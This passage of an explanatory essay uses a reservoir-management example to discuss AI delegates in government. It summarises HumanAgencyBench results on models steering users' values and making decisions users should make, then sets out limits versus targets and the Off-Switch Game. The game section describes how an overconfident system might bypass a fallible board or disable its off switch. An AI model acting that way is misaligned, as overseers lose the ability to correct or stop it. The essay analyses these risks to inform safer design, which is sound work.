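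Delegates could also make things worse. A large farm might have a better delegate than its neighbours, and 4,000 delegates objecting to every plan could overwhelm the board, which might then use more AI to answer them. Using a delegate also means handing over decisions, as with the automatic voting in Alfvén's novel. A delegate helps its owner keep control only if it asks what she wants, tells her when she is wrong, and leaves the important choices to her.

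*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 AI models for habits of this kind. It defines human agency as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their own future through their actions. Another AI model wrote the test questions, and the researchers kept 500 varied ones for each of six behaviours.

| Behaviour | What a good answer does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects the user's unusual priorities | 42.1% |
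| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim that the user has made | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Helps the user work out the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or personal adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24.2% |

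Each answer started with ten points and lost points for each fault. In one test, a student wanted help understanding a statistic without being told the solution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested an experiment and asked guiding questions, which earned all ten points. Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer and got zero.

In a test of whether models leave important decisions to the user, Anthropic's models scored an average of 59.5% and xAI's 17.8%. Models typically hesitated, then recommended a course of action anyway. In early trials they had consistently left such decisions to the user, so Sturgeon and colleagues added arguments for why the AI should choose, such as the user's stress, and a tired minister might well use the same arguments.

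Anthropic's models also had the lowest average for respecting unusual values, at 25.1%, while Meta's had the highest, at 56.2%. In these tests, a user might care more about palindromes than money, and the model lost points for steering them back towards money. A good delegate would need both to leave decisions to people and to respect their values. For example, it should let a farmer decide whether to save her grandmother's unprofitable orchard. If she decides to save it, the delegate should argue for the orchard to get water, without trying to change her mind.

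Newer models were not reliably better. Several of the latest models tested asked clarifying questions far more often than older ones, scoring between 62% and 81%. But Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24% on maintaining social boundaries, down from around 90% for Claude 3.5 models.

All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's may behave quite differently. The tests were in English and covered only a single reply, whereas a delegate would work for someone for years. OpenAI's o3 scored the answers. When 468 people rated 900 of them, o3 agreed with their average more closely than individual raters did, though people disagreed a lot about what supports someone's agency. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. A model that raised its score by always asking a question would be very annoying and no more respectful.

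### Limits instead of targets

If people lost control of the reservoir and the system carried out its own plans, the damage would depend on its objective. If that objective were to maximise the river's flow, its best plan in the drought would be to send all 60 million cubic metres downstream and leave none for people.

The board could have set limits instead. It might require at least 20 million cubic metres for the river and 12 million for homes, or about 110 litres per person per day. People would then decide how to divide the remaining 28 million between farms and factories. Once the river has its 20 million, the system gains nothing by taking more water from anyone. Limits matter more as governments move to AI agents because, as the OECD working group explains, a person sets the goal and the boundaries but no longer directs each step.

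British climate policy already works roughly like this. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, ministers set a legal limit on the country's emissions for each five-year period, with Parliament's approval. They then choose how to stay within it, for instance by insulating homes or taxing fuel.

A limit on harm does not protect people by itself. A valley with no people would leave plenty of water for the fish, so the board also needs to set a minimum for homes. If the board guaranteed each resident 110 litres a day, every person who moved away would free 40 cubic metres a year for other uses, which would create an incentive to have fewer residents. A fixed 12 million for the town removes that incentive, though the board would have to raise the figure if the town grew.

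Bostrom has pointed out that an AI that has to make exactly a million paperclips can never be completely certain it has counted correctly, so it might use ever more resources to check. A water system might similarly hold back far more than 20 million cubic metres in case its gauges were wrong. The board can reduce this risk by stating how much certainty is enough.

Limits can also conflict. If a worse drought left only 30 million cubic metres, no plan could provide the 32 million that the river and the homes need together. Biologists could estimate how many fish would survive on less water, but that would not settle how many the valley ought to keep, so the system should return that choice to the board.

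### A machine with a reason to wait

A rule can easily require an AI system to return a choice to people, but a capable system might have reason to avoid doing so. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would do better by letting people stop it. Russell, who co-wrote the paper, wants AI to remain unsure what people want.

In the off-switch game, the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. It aims to do what is best for the person but doesn't know exactly what that is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game (2017)* describes the value of the action as set by chance and known to the person but not the machine.

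Suppose the water system is considering closing the main irrigation canal for a month. It estimates a 70% chance that this would help the valley, worth 10 points, and a 30% chance that it would do harm, worth −20 points, perhaps because young orchards would die. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it asks a board that always knows best, the board allows the closure only when it would help, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 points on average. The system therefore gains 6 points by leaving its off switch alone.

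The result changes if the board makes mistakes or the system is more confident.

| System's estimate that closing the canal helps | Acts at once | Asks a board that is always right | Asks a board that is wrong 20% of the time | Asks a board that approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 4.4 | 1 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 8.5 |

At 70% confidence, the system does better by asking the board unless the board is wrong at least about 46% of the time, but at 95% it does better by bypassing any board that is wrong more than about 10% of the time. An overconfident system is therefore hard to correct. Developers can't solve this by making the system as unsure as possible, because a system with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty reduces a system's usefulness more when it has more options to choose from, as a system used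 in government would.

The game also assumes that the machine is trying to serve the person. A system whose only goal was a full river would gain nothing from the board's opinion. The off switch must also be the machine's only source of information about what people want. If it could learn this in other ways, it might disable the switch, close the canal, observe the effect on the orchards, and then decide whether to reopen it. Today's language models do not choose by calculating points in this way, so the game gives designers an aim but does not provide a finished method.

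Even a well-designed system has a reason to wait for people only if they know enough about the valley to stop the bad plans and let the good ones through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery, where the child should not be given an off switch. A board that approves every plan also gives the system no reason to wait, because the system would do just as well by ignoring it.
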